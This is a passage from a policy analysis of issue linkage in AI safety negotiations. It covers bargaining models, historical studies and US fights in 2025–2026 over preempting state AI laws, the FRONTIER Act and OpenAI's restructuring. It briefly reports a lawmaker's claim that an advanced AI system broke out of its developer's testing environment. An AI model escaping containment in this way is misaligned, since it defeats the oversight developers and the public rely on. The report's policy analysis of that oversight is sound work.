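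In most real talks, each side can make counteroffers. The Nash bargaining solution, the package that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, is a rough guide to the outcome. At *p* = 0.3, a deal on all three issues gives the developer a gain of 5.6 and the regulator a gain of 10.2, for a product of about 57. Testing and the rulebook give about 45, and every other package gives much less. The three-issue deal remains the Nash solution for any *p* above about 0.14.

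### How an added issue can help, hurt or end the talks

Sebenius described three effects of adding an issue, and each can occur in this example. The developer's draft at *p* = 0.3 produces a one-sided gain. The developer goes from losing 3 to gaining 6, while the regulator's payoff falls from 5 to 2.

Adding the rulebook creates joint gains if *p* is only 0.1. Without it, there is no zone of agreement, because the developer would lose at least 3 in any deal but expects to lose only 1.2 if talks fail. Both sides much prefer a deal on all three issues, including the rulebook, to no deal.

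An added issue can destroy a zone of agreement only if the numbers change. Suppose that *p* is 1/2, so the two sides could agree on testing alone. The regulator mentions the rulebook, and the developer tells its investors that it will sign nothing without one. The regulator then learns that its supporters in the states are furious and that it would lose 13 points from the rulebook instead of 3. A deal on all three issues is now worth 2 to the regulator, less than the 3 it expects from waiting, and the developer can't easily return to testing alone after its public statement. The two sides have lost the original deal even though both would still accept it on its merits.

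Adding an issue can also eliminate the zone of possible agreement by requiring another party's consent. The regulator and the developer can agree on voluntary testing by themselves. If they make testing conditional on the rulebook, the deal will fail unless Congress acts.

### What the example leaves out

The table assumes the rulebook is certain once the parties agree to it. Suppose instead that Congress passes it with probability *q*, and that the developer must accept testing and audits even if Congress doesn't act. The developer expects −7 + 9*q* from the full package. It accepts only if *q* is at least 38 percent when *p* = 0.3, or at least 64 percent when *p* = 0.1. The regulator expects 15 − 3*q*, so it does better if the rulebook never passes. A developer that works this out will doubt that the regulator will lobby hard for the rulebook.

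Points for separate issues may not simply add up, either. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* presents an economic model of how many agreements governments should sign. In the model, linking separate issues helps cooperation because strong enforcement on one can support weak enforcement on another. Linking helps more when the issues are substitutes, meaning that losing one hurts more if the other is already gone. The opposite is true when they are complements, meaning that each is worth less without the other. Testing and audits are substitutes if they catch many of the same problems, because losing one then does little harm while the other remains. They are complements if auditors can do little without test results.

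Adding the rulebook may also change *p*. Members of Congress who would have voted for a testing statute might wait for the negotiated package. That would make the statute less likely and weaken the regulator if the talks failed. Or the statute might contain a national rulebook, and then the developer would lose much less than 12 from it.

The column for both sides together omits the effects on everyone else. Adding the rulebook to testing and audits raises the total from 8 to 14. If states and their residents lose more than 6 points from that addition, the wider deal is worse overall than testing and audits alone, even though both negotiators prefer it to no deal.

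Wider talks also take longer and need more staff. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that even the early proponents of linkage stressed its higher transaction costs. Even small transaction costs can matter. If bargaining over the rulebook takes 2 points from the regulator, that loss cancels the whole gain from adding the rulebook at *p* = 1/2 when the regulator drafts.

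### Evidence from military alliances

A negotiator can't use arithmetic to work out whether real parties agree more often when someone adds an issue. Researchers have found this hard to measure because archives preserve treaties better than records of failed talks. A study that covers only successful talks can't show whether an offer to link issues made success more likely.

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined a database of alliance treaties with new data on failed talks, which he identified through diplomatic histories. The data covered 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, 127 of which ended without an alliance. He compared talks in which a state offered trade cooperation with similar talks in which no state did.

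In alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade raised the probability of an alliance by an estimated 36 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because historians may have missed some trade offers in talks that collapsed. Allowing for such gaps reduces the estimated effect to at most 23 points. An effect of that size would still be substantial, but the evidence comes from few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer of any kind, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade.

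Skeptics had argued that an offer to link issues can look like weakness, or that states add issues mainly to deals they would have reached anyway. Comparing similar talks helps with the second objection only to the extent that the data capture what made the talks similar. For example, two governments that already trusted each other might have been more likely both to discuss trade and to form an alliance.

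The result for earlier years is more useful to a negotiator. Between 1815 and 1859, when European governments placed less value on free trade, an offer of trade lowered the probability of an alliance by 51 percentage points. The sample was small and he urged great caution, but the contrast fits the theory that an added issue helps only if the other side wants it. A regulator should therefore find out how much a particular developer values a national rulebook, since a company that operates mainly in one state might care little about it.

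The dissertation *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* examined whether alliances held for buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are at high risk of invasion. Buffer states in alliances with trade provisions were invaded less often than other buffer states, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations. This suggests that a linked issue can give both sides a reason to keep their word.

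These findings apply only partly to AI regulation. A government that offered trade in 1890 could usually grant it, whereas a regulator that offers a national rulebook depends on Congress. The study also counted every alliance as a success, whatever its terms, so it would count the deal that leaves the regulator with 2 points the same as the one that gives it 12. Poast's evidence therefore supports the claim that adding a valued issue makes agreement more likely, but it doesn't show that the side adding the issue gets better terms.

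### Evidence from farm trade

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied talks in which the United States asked Japan and the European Union to open their farm markets. Concessions were difficult because farmers in both places had strong political support. She found that Japan and the EU made larger concessions when the talks formally tied farming to industrial trade.

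The effect sizes come from Davis's earlier working paper on the same talks, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), which covered 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU between 1970 and 1999. She rated each outcome as no, minor or major liberalization, and each link between farming and other sectors from zero to three. With other factors held constant, moving from no link to the strongest link raised the probability of major liberalization by 70 percentage points for Japan, with a margin of 11, and by 41 points for the EU.

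The strength of the link between issues mattered in past trade talks. In the Tokyo Round in the 1970s, countries could skip any of the ten agreements they disliked. *Agricultural Trade*, a review by Schoppa, describes agriculture as a side issue in that round. In the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, countries had to accept or reject the whole package, and Japan ended its ban on rice imports.

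Davis explains this through lobbying inside the country making the concession. When industrial exporters saw that they would gain nothing unless their government also made concessions on farming, they pressed it to do so. In December 1991, the head of the world trade body proposed a draft that tied all the sectors together, and Japan's export association endorsed it at once. At Asia-Pacific talks in 1998, where countries could set their own pace for each sector, Japanese business stayed largely silent and Japan refused to make even a small concession on fish.

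Her figures look more precise than they probably are. Nearly all the strongest links come from the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. Anything else that made countries more open to farm reform in those years could account for part of the effect. She also counted each product as a separate case, although the same governments often settled many products together. And she rated replacing an import quota with a tariff as major liberalization, even though a high enough tariff can keep out nearly as many imports.

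The lobbying explanation, that linking issues creates new allies, should apply better to legislatures than to companies. A member of Congress who cares mainly about a national rulebook might vote for mandatory testing if a bill ties the two together. The same bill would give state attorneys general a reason to oppose testing they might otherwise have supported. Inside a developer, staff who deal with state regulators could press their colleagues to accept testing in return for the rulebook, but a chief executive can settle that argument in a day, so their support is less likely to change the outcome.

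Negotiators could also obtain concessions without adding an issue. A formal ruling that Japan had broken trade rules raised the probability of major liberalization by 66 percentage points, almost as much as the strongest link between issues, although such rulings had no clear effect on the EU. A regulator that can show a developer is already breaking a legal duty may not have to give up anything in return for compliance.

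### Laboratory evidence

Negotiators may miss a good trade. In a typical experiment, two people with private score sheets bargain over several issues. One has a lot to gain on an issue where the other has little to lose, so trading is better for both than splitting every issue down the middle.

Mansbridge and Martin summarize almost half a century of research on such failures. Fixed-pie bias, the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, can keep up to 60 percent of participants from seeing possible gains. A regulator with this bias would see that it would lose 3 points on the rulebook and refuse to discuss it, without asking what the developer would offer in return.

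Self-serving bias, the tendency to read the facts in one's own favor, often leads to impasse even when both sides could gain. In the example, suppose the regulator puts the chance of a statute at 60 percent and the developer puts it at 20 percent. The regulator believes *p* is above 7/12, so it leaves out the rulebook and insists on testing and audits. The developer expects to lose only 2.4 without a deal, so it refuses one in which it would lose 7. The talks fail, although each side, by its own estimate, would have preferred a deal on all three issues.

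Researchers usually give participants in these experiments their issues and scores. The results therefore show how well people find trades within an agenda, but are little evidence of whether to widen one. Professional negotiators have more experience than most participants, but they must estimate values that nobody has written down, and they answer to superiors who may disagree about those values.

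The research also supports telling the other side one's priorities and asking about theirs. But if a regulator admits that it loses only 3 points on the rulebook, the developer may offer less for it. The regulator can reduce that risk by revealing only that testing matters more to it than audits, or by proposing two packages that it values equally and asking which the developer prefers.

### Tests before adding an issue

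Negotiators can begin by scoring the packages, even roughly, as in the example. Sebenius notes that they make such comparisons anyway whenever they judge one package better than another. Analysts have used formal versions of the method in negotiations over the Panama Canal and American bases in the Philippines. The regulator can then use its own scores to answer several questions.

**Would the developer agree without the addition?** It would if *p* is at least 7/12 and the regulator drafts, so adding the rulebook would give the developer 3 points unnecessarily. The regulator should use the developer's estimate of *p*, as far as it can learn it.

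**Could the developer get the issue anyway?** If Congress might pass a national rulebook without a deal on testing, the developer has less reason to make concessions to get it. At *p* = 0.3, the developer accepts all three issues only if it puts the chance of Congress doing so below about 62 percent. A lower chance still reduces how much it will concede.

**Who has to deliver it, and by when?** The regulator should be able to name the committee, the votes and a date. If it can't, it is only offering to try, and the developer may reasonably also offer only to try.

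**Who outside the negotiation could lose?** For the rulebook, states are the obvious example. If they could lose more than the 6 points that the rulebook adds for the two negotiators, the regulator should bring them into the negotiation or narrow the rulebook until they would lose less than that.

If the developer will write the final text, the regulator should first secure agreement that any deal that includes the rulebook must also include testing.

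**How wrong can the estimates be?** If the regulator drafts and *p* = 0.3, the rulebook's burden on the regulator could be as high as 10 points before the regulator would do better with audits alone. At *p* = 1/2, the limit is 5, because testing alone is then available. A regulator unsure whether the burden is 3 or 6 can safely add the rulebook at *p* = 0.3, but not at *p* = 1/2.

### Signs that an addition is going wrong

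One sign is that the original issue shrinks while the new one stays the same size. If the draft keeps the audits and the full rulebook but cuts testing to a share *s* of the original program, the package is worth 10*s* + 2 to the regulator. At *p* = 0.3, the regulator is better off with audits alone once less than 30 percent of the testing is left. At *p* = 1/2, it could have had full testing without the rulebook, and it is better off with that once less than 80 percent is left. A regulator that calculates this limit before the talks is less likely to accept a series of small cuts that together cross it.

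The added issue may also grow. A rulebook first meant to replace state testing laws might come to cover state laws on privacy or deepfakes. The regulator's estimate of 3 points would then no longer apply, nor would the substantive reason for linking the issues.

Timing can also reveal a problem. If state laws would lapse when the agreement is signed but testing would start only after further talks on methods, the developer gets its half of the deal first. Another warning sign is if the developer starts treating the rulebook as settled and asks for something new in return for testing.

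Finally, the reason for adding an issue may disappear during the talks. A stalled bill can pass quickly, as SB 315 did in Illinois. If a similar change raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, a regulator that drafts the offer could get 15 points without the rulebook, and would lose 3 points by keeping to its original plan. The regulator should therefore describe the rulebook as a possible part of a package until the parties agree on the whole package, so it can withdraw the offer without breaking a promise.

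## A worked case: trading limits on state AI laws for federal safety rules

In 2025 and 2026, politicians in Washington argued over a real version of the trade in the example, a national rulebook in return for safety duties on developers. The real negotiations involved more parties. Members of Congress bargained with each other and with the White House, while developers, states and campaign groups lobbied them.

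### Preemption with nothing in return

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill and tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote shows that preemption had little chance in the Senate when its supporters offered no federal AI rules in return, though the margin may overstate the opposition, since senators sometimes join the winning side once the result is clear.

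They tried again in November, when Trump urged House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defense bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the party was considering it. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) explains that members often attach unrelated measures to this bill because many lawmakers think Congress has to pass it every year. An advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen replied that Congress should set minimum national standards and leave state laws in place. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

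Both times, supporters of preemption added something that other people wanted but that had nothing to do with AI safety. Defenders of state laws could refuse, because those laws stayed in force if Congress did nothing.

### Pressure on the states by executive order

Trump then tried to make states worse off without a deal. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband program. This condition was coercive linkage, because a state could lose broadband money unless it gave way on AI.

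The order's effect on states is hard to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and that the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have given the old law's critics leverage, although Colorado's legislators might have wanted a lighter law anyway. The order did not deter every state. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer.

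The order's legal force was also uncertain. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal regulation displaces laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to displace state laws either. A later president could also revoke the order, so developers that wanted lasting national rules still needed Congress to pass a law.

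In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". This put a federal standard on the agenda but gave defenders of state laws little reason to accept limits on those laws. EPIC said the framework offered little protection.

### The Great American AI Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let states keep their laws on how people use and deploy them.

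Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office said the draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

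In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pass checks by licensed auditors every six months. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. These duties would have expired after three years along with the limits on states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Neither side would therefore have kept its gain after its concession ended.

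The draft also covered workforce programs, cybersecurity and research. Those additions might have attracted members who cared little about frontier models. But because of them, as many as eight House committees would have had to consider the bill, according to Saxena's report below.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. The commission's co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, opposed any preemption of states' power to regulate AI development. Opposition also came from a Republican,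 Rep. Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Opponents could refuse the draft partly because it offered them much that they already had. Its duties for frontier developers appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which would remain in force if talks failed. So the draft's additional benefits, such as federal enforcement and more frequent audits, had to compensate for everything that states would lose.

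Trahan was especially vulnerable to pressure because the draft needed Democratic support to count as bipartisan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran ads in Massachusetts that week urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, gave opponents a test for a national standard, which he said "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought states had already done far more on matters such as child safety. The sponsors could meet his test by adding federal protections or displacing fewer state laws.

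### The White House's talks with Senator Blackburn

The White House was considering a different exchange. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reported on 10 June that the White House was negotiating with key senators and that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was leading work on the text. The package would have blocked state AI regulation for three years in exchange for age verification and two bills on online harms. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms protect users under 17. The NO FAKES Act would hold AI companies liable for using someone's voice or likeness without permission.

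Blackburn had proposed much weaker preemption in March. Her draft also included both bills, but it displaced state laws only where they conflicted with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. If the reported terms were accurate, she was now willing to concede more to the White House on state laws, perhaps because its support would help the two bills pass.

The trade could win over legislators who cared about children or performers and had no strong view on frontier AI. It also brought free speech groups into the talks as new opponents. The package did badly on Steinhauser's test because it could have displaced a state law requiring audits of frontier models without creating a federal audit to replace it. Its age checks and likeness rights do nothing about catastrophic risk. In Haas's terms, this was a tactical linkage. The package would have come closer to passing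 the test if it had displaced only state laws on child safety and likenesses, or had included duties for frontier developers.

Congress had not enacted it by late November. At that time, Broadband Breakfast described the executive order, the framework and the trade commission's proposed statement as the main attempts to override state AI laws, and noted that none was a statute.

### A narrower bill in July

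Obernolte and Trahan revised their draft for seven weeks. They moved most of its other subjects into separate bills and introduced the frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The table compares the two versions.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
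| How long | Three years unless renewed | No end date |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Annual audits; for the very largest developers, also ongoing assessment with a report at least every six months |

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill matches preemption to the functions it takes over from states. This partly met Steinhauser's objection. Under Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states would also keep laws of general application, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive unless a court decided it concerned catastrophic risk.

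The wording of Section 9, however, leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. Read alone, "new" might mean only duties that states create after the federal act passes. But according to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, so the sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws as well.

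Narrower preemption won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some changes but objected that the sponsors had removed the three-year limit, so states would lose their powers permanently. ARI also said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

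Its most practical objection was that the bill would displace state rules at once, while the federal market for auditors might take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support part of this objection. Officials would have 180 days to write licensing rules for the organizations that assess the largest developers. Those developers would then have up to a year to hire one, counted from the first license to an organization with capacity. Developers would also have a year after enactment to publish their safety plans. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own rules in the same areas.

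Splitting the draft simplified the route through Congress but did not bring the safety bill to a vote. Eleven bills based on the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

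The Senate was no closer. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, had been working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the senators' talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote on amendments would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. A party that expected to win seats also had a reason to wait, though Cruz said he wanted to move forward.

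### The case for one rulebook

Industry mainly argues that companies operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow many different sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December 2026 where CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, set out the difficulties. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said smaller businesses could bear especially heavy costs, and that some services might withdraw from states where complying was too difficult.

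Another argument for a national rule is that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China, as Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed both versions of the bill, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. For catastrophic risks, a national rule also has an advantage unrelated to compliance costs. A model trained under one state's rules can cause damage in another, so residents of a state with strict rules may still depend on what other states require.

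CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of what the narrower FRONTIER Act would save.

Several of these arguments support a broader law better than they support the July bill. That bill would leave child protection, including age verification, to the states, so it wouldn't resolve Schruers's example. Its duties would fall on developers of the most advanced models, which are rarely small businesses. These companies face overlapping frontier laws in three states and could face more. But if the main laws remain similar, a single compliance system can satisfy most of them, so replacing them would save a limited amount.

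### The states' case

At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued that states had acted because Congress had not. He called states "laboratories of democracy" that could test different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples. The FRONTIER Act is some evidence that states can provide such examples, since its sponsors had state frontier laws to work from.

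States can sometimes also respond faster to new risks. Fiefia said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He attributed a three-year limit to the federal bill, but that limit was in the June draft. The July text had no end date, so states could regain their powers only if Congress acted. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that states had protected families and communities over two decades while Congress stalled.

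States do not always act quickly, though. Fiefia had withdrawn his own bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier that year and planned to bring it back. When the largest states act, their laws can effectively set rules for people elsewhere who had no vote on them. Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is fairly close to the one in the July bill, although he criticized the bill's preemption.

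Schruers and Butler were closer than their organizations' earlier statements might suggest. Schruers said the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption for its own sake. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and then let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. A strict federal law could give Schruers much of the uniformity he wanted, because states would have less reason to add to it. The two would still disagree about what should happen when a state wants to go further.

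### The election and the November rewrite

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five more.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption, under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It also reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to create its own successors and people play only a small part, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released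 the full text by 29 November.

This changed the trade substantially. Suppose that one state requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours and another allows 15 days. The July bill, which requires a report within 72 hours, would displace both state rules. A federal floor would displace only the 15-day rule, which is easier to meet, so a developer operating in both states would still have to report within 24 hours.

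A floor might still reduce duplicate paperwork, especially if more states copied Illinois, which accepts compliance with equivalent federal rules. But it would be worth much less to developers than the full rulebook in the example. A floor could also cause disputes over which law is more protective. For example, a state might require faster reports but of fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide whether its law still applied.

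### Why the terms changed

The election probably improved what Trahan and her party could expect if the talks failed. Before it, failure might have left Democrats facing another Congress in which Republicans controlled the agenda. Afterward, they could wait until they took control in January and write the next draft themselves. That made Obernolte's planned December vote less attractive to them, because a deal then would have meant accepting permanent limits on strong state laws.

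Developers' prospects without a deal probably got worse. More states now had governments that might pass new AI laws, and more had Democratic attorneys general who could enforce them. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. Members of Congress were also promising investigations and proposing stricter bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

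The timing fits this explanation, since the outline came 16 days after the vote. Politico's report that Trahan might go ahead without her Republican partner fits it too. She needed him in July because his party controlled the House and its committees, but she would need House Republicans much less in January.

But a strict federal law would still be hard to pass after the election. Trump could veto one, and he had sought broad preemption since 2025. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats would have 56. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House members beyond their reported total. State laws therefore threatened developers more than an imminent federal statute did.

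This makes the rewrite harder to explain by leverage alone. If developers had become more eager for a national rulebook, Trahan could have kept the preemption clause and demanded stricter audits in return, but she removed most of what they wanted. She may have thought public pressure would win Republican support anyway, or valued stronger state laws for their own sake. The outline could also have been an opening position that left her some preemption to offer later for Republican votes.

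The summer's AI incidents are another possible cause. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the July bill, Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such incidents would give legislators a reason to demand fuller incident reports, as the November version reportedly does, but they explain the move to a floor less well. The sponsors knew of that incident in July and still proposed to displace strong and weak state laws alike. By November, Obernolte had seen the same news as Trahan and had not accepted her changes.

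The incidents may also have influenced the election. One exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about AI safety with objections to local data centers, so it can't show how many voters were reacting to the incidents. If many were, the incidents helped cause the change in power, and the two are not rival explanations.

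Finally, Trahan had been under pressure from her own side since June, and the sponsors had already narrowed the preemption clause once before anyone voted. She might have continued to narrow it even if Republicans had kept the House, though she would then have needed them to bring the bill to a vote. On the available evidence, earlier opposition is the best explanation for the narrower clause, while the election best explains why she could propose a floor without Obernolte's agreement. A draft with floor preemption from before 3 November would weaken the case that the election made this possible.

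## Using pressure from another matter

By November 2026, the national rulebook on offer in Congress was worth much less to developers than it had been in June. A government with little to offer may still be able to make another decision depend on a safety commitment, such as whether to approve a developer's corporate restructuring, grant a permit for its data center or buy its software.

Unlike an exchange, coercive linkage leaves the developer worse off than if nobody had raised the second issue. The developer must either make the safety commitment in return for something it would have had anyway, or refuse and lose that thing. Threatening a stricter statute on testing to get a testing agreement is not linkage, because both concern testing.

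When both sides freely agree to an exchange, each probably expects to gain from it. If a developer signs under coercion, that shows only that it preferred the deal to the threatened harm, so it may look for a way out once the threat is gone.

### When a developer believes the threat

Suppose the developer would lose *H* if the government carried out its threat. The government will do so with probability *r* if the developer refuses the commitment, and with probability *s* if the developer complies. Complying saves the developer (*r* − *s*)*H* on average, so it complies only if the commitment costs less than that. Even a very large *H* gives the developer little reason to comply if it doubts that the government will act, or expects to suffer the harm either way.

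A threat is more believable if carrying it out would do little harm to the party making it. A ministry that relies on a developer's model every day would hurt itself by canceling the contract, unless it has another supplier ready. An official who withholds an approval may lose almost nothing.

The threat should also be lawful. Developers take a threat less seriously if their lawyers expect a court to block it, but they don't ignore it, because customers may leave before the court rules. And the negotiator needs authority over the second matter. A safety institute can't credibly threaten to refuse a building permit unless the permitting office has agreed to cooperate.

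Finally, the developer must expect that if it complies, the government will withdraw the threat. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only with an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. If officials keep returning with new demands, *s* approaches *r*, and the developer has little reason to agree to the first. A written condition and a formal end to the review make the assurance easier to believe.

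Making a threat harsher can weaken it. A ban on all of a developer's government business would cost the developer more than losing one contract, but it would also disrupt more agencies and be easier to challenge in court.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later put its business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable programs, but the new corporation would have controlled the business.

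Two state attorneys general could obstruct OpenAI's restructuring plan: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the company was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operated. Both enforce laws that require charities to use their assets for their stated purposes. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring, although they weren't issuing an ordinary license. Delay would have been expensive for OpenAI because its investor SoftBank could reduce a planned $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

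The attorneys general met the conditions for a credible threat fairly well. Suing over charitable assets is part of their job, and each could end the uncertainty by declining to object.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two offices. In September the attorneys general wrote to the company about deaths reportedly linked to chatbots and raised safety as part of their review. On 28 October Jennings issued a statement of no objection, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Jennings's office listed these terms among others:

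- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and can attend the corporation's board meetings.
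- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the corporation's board.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

The power to halt a release is a substantial gain. The White House accord gives its board committees no such explicit power.

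Critics, including the campaign group Public Citizen, doubted that the nonprofit would really control the business. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors would largely be supervising themselves. The restructuring also removed earlier caps on investors' profits and left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the corporation. The terms that Jennings's office listed did not require outside testing or publication of the committee's decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether the committee has used its power.

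These gaps arose partly because the attorneys general's leverage came from charity law. That law gave them a strong claim to decide who controlled OpenAI and for what purpose, but a weaker claim to decide how the company tested its models.

Once OpenAI had restructured, the attorneys general could no longer withhold their consent. They still had the promised notice of governance changes and their ordinary power to sue. The deadline for the second separate director passed on 28 October 2026. Outsiders can check that term more easily than most of the others, by comparing the two boards. Bonta gained another source of pressure in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. He can enforce its duties on frontier developers whether or not they need anything from his office.

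### Conditions on federal data-center sites

In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which used federal land to influence how developers built AI infrastructure. The order required the defense and energy departments to each find at least three sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centers. Companies would have to pay the full cost of building and running the data centers, supply enough clean power to match their needs, and meet labor and security standards. They would also have to evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there.

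This was exchange linkage, since no developer had a right to federal land and any of them could build elsewhere. A developer with good private sites could have ignored the testing condition, so it would have put the most pressure on developers that could not easily find power and land on the private market.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it. His replacement order still offered federal sites for data centers but dropped the requirement to evaluate models, so developers could seek the land without making the safety promise.

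If the government had already put the evaluations into signed leases, a new president would have had to renegotiate the leases or choose not to enforce them, which would have been harder than revoking the order.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

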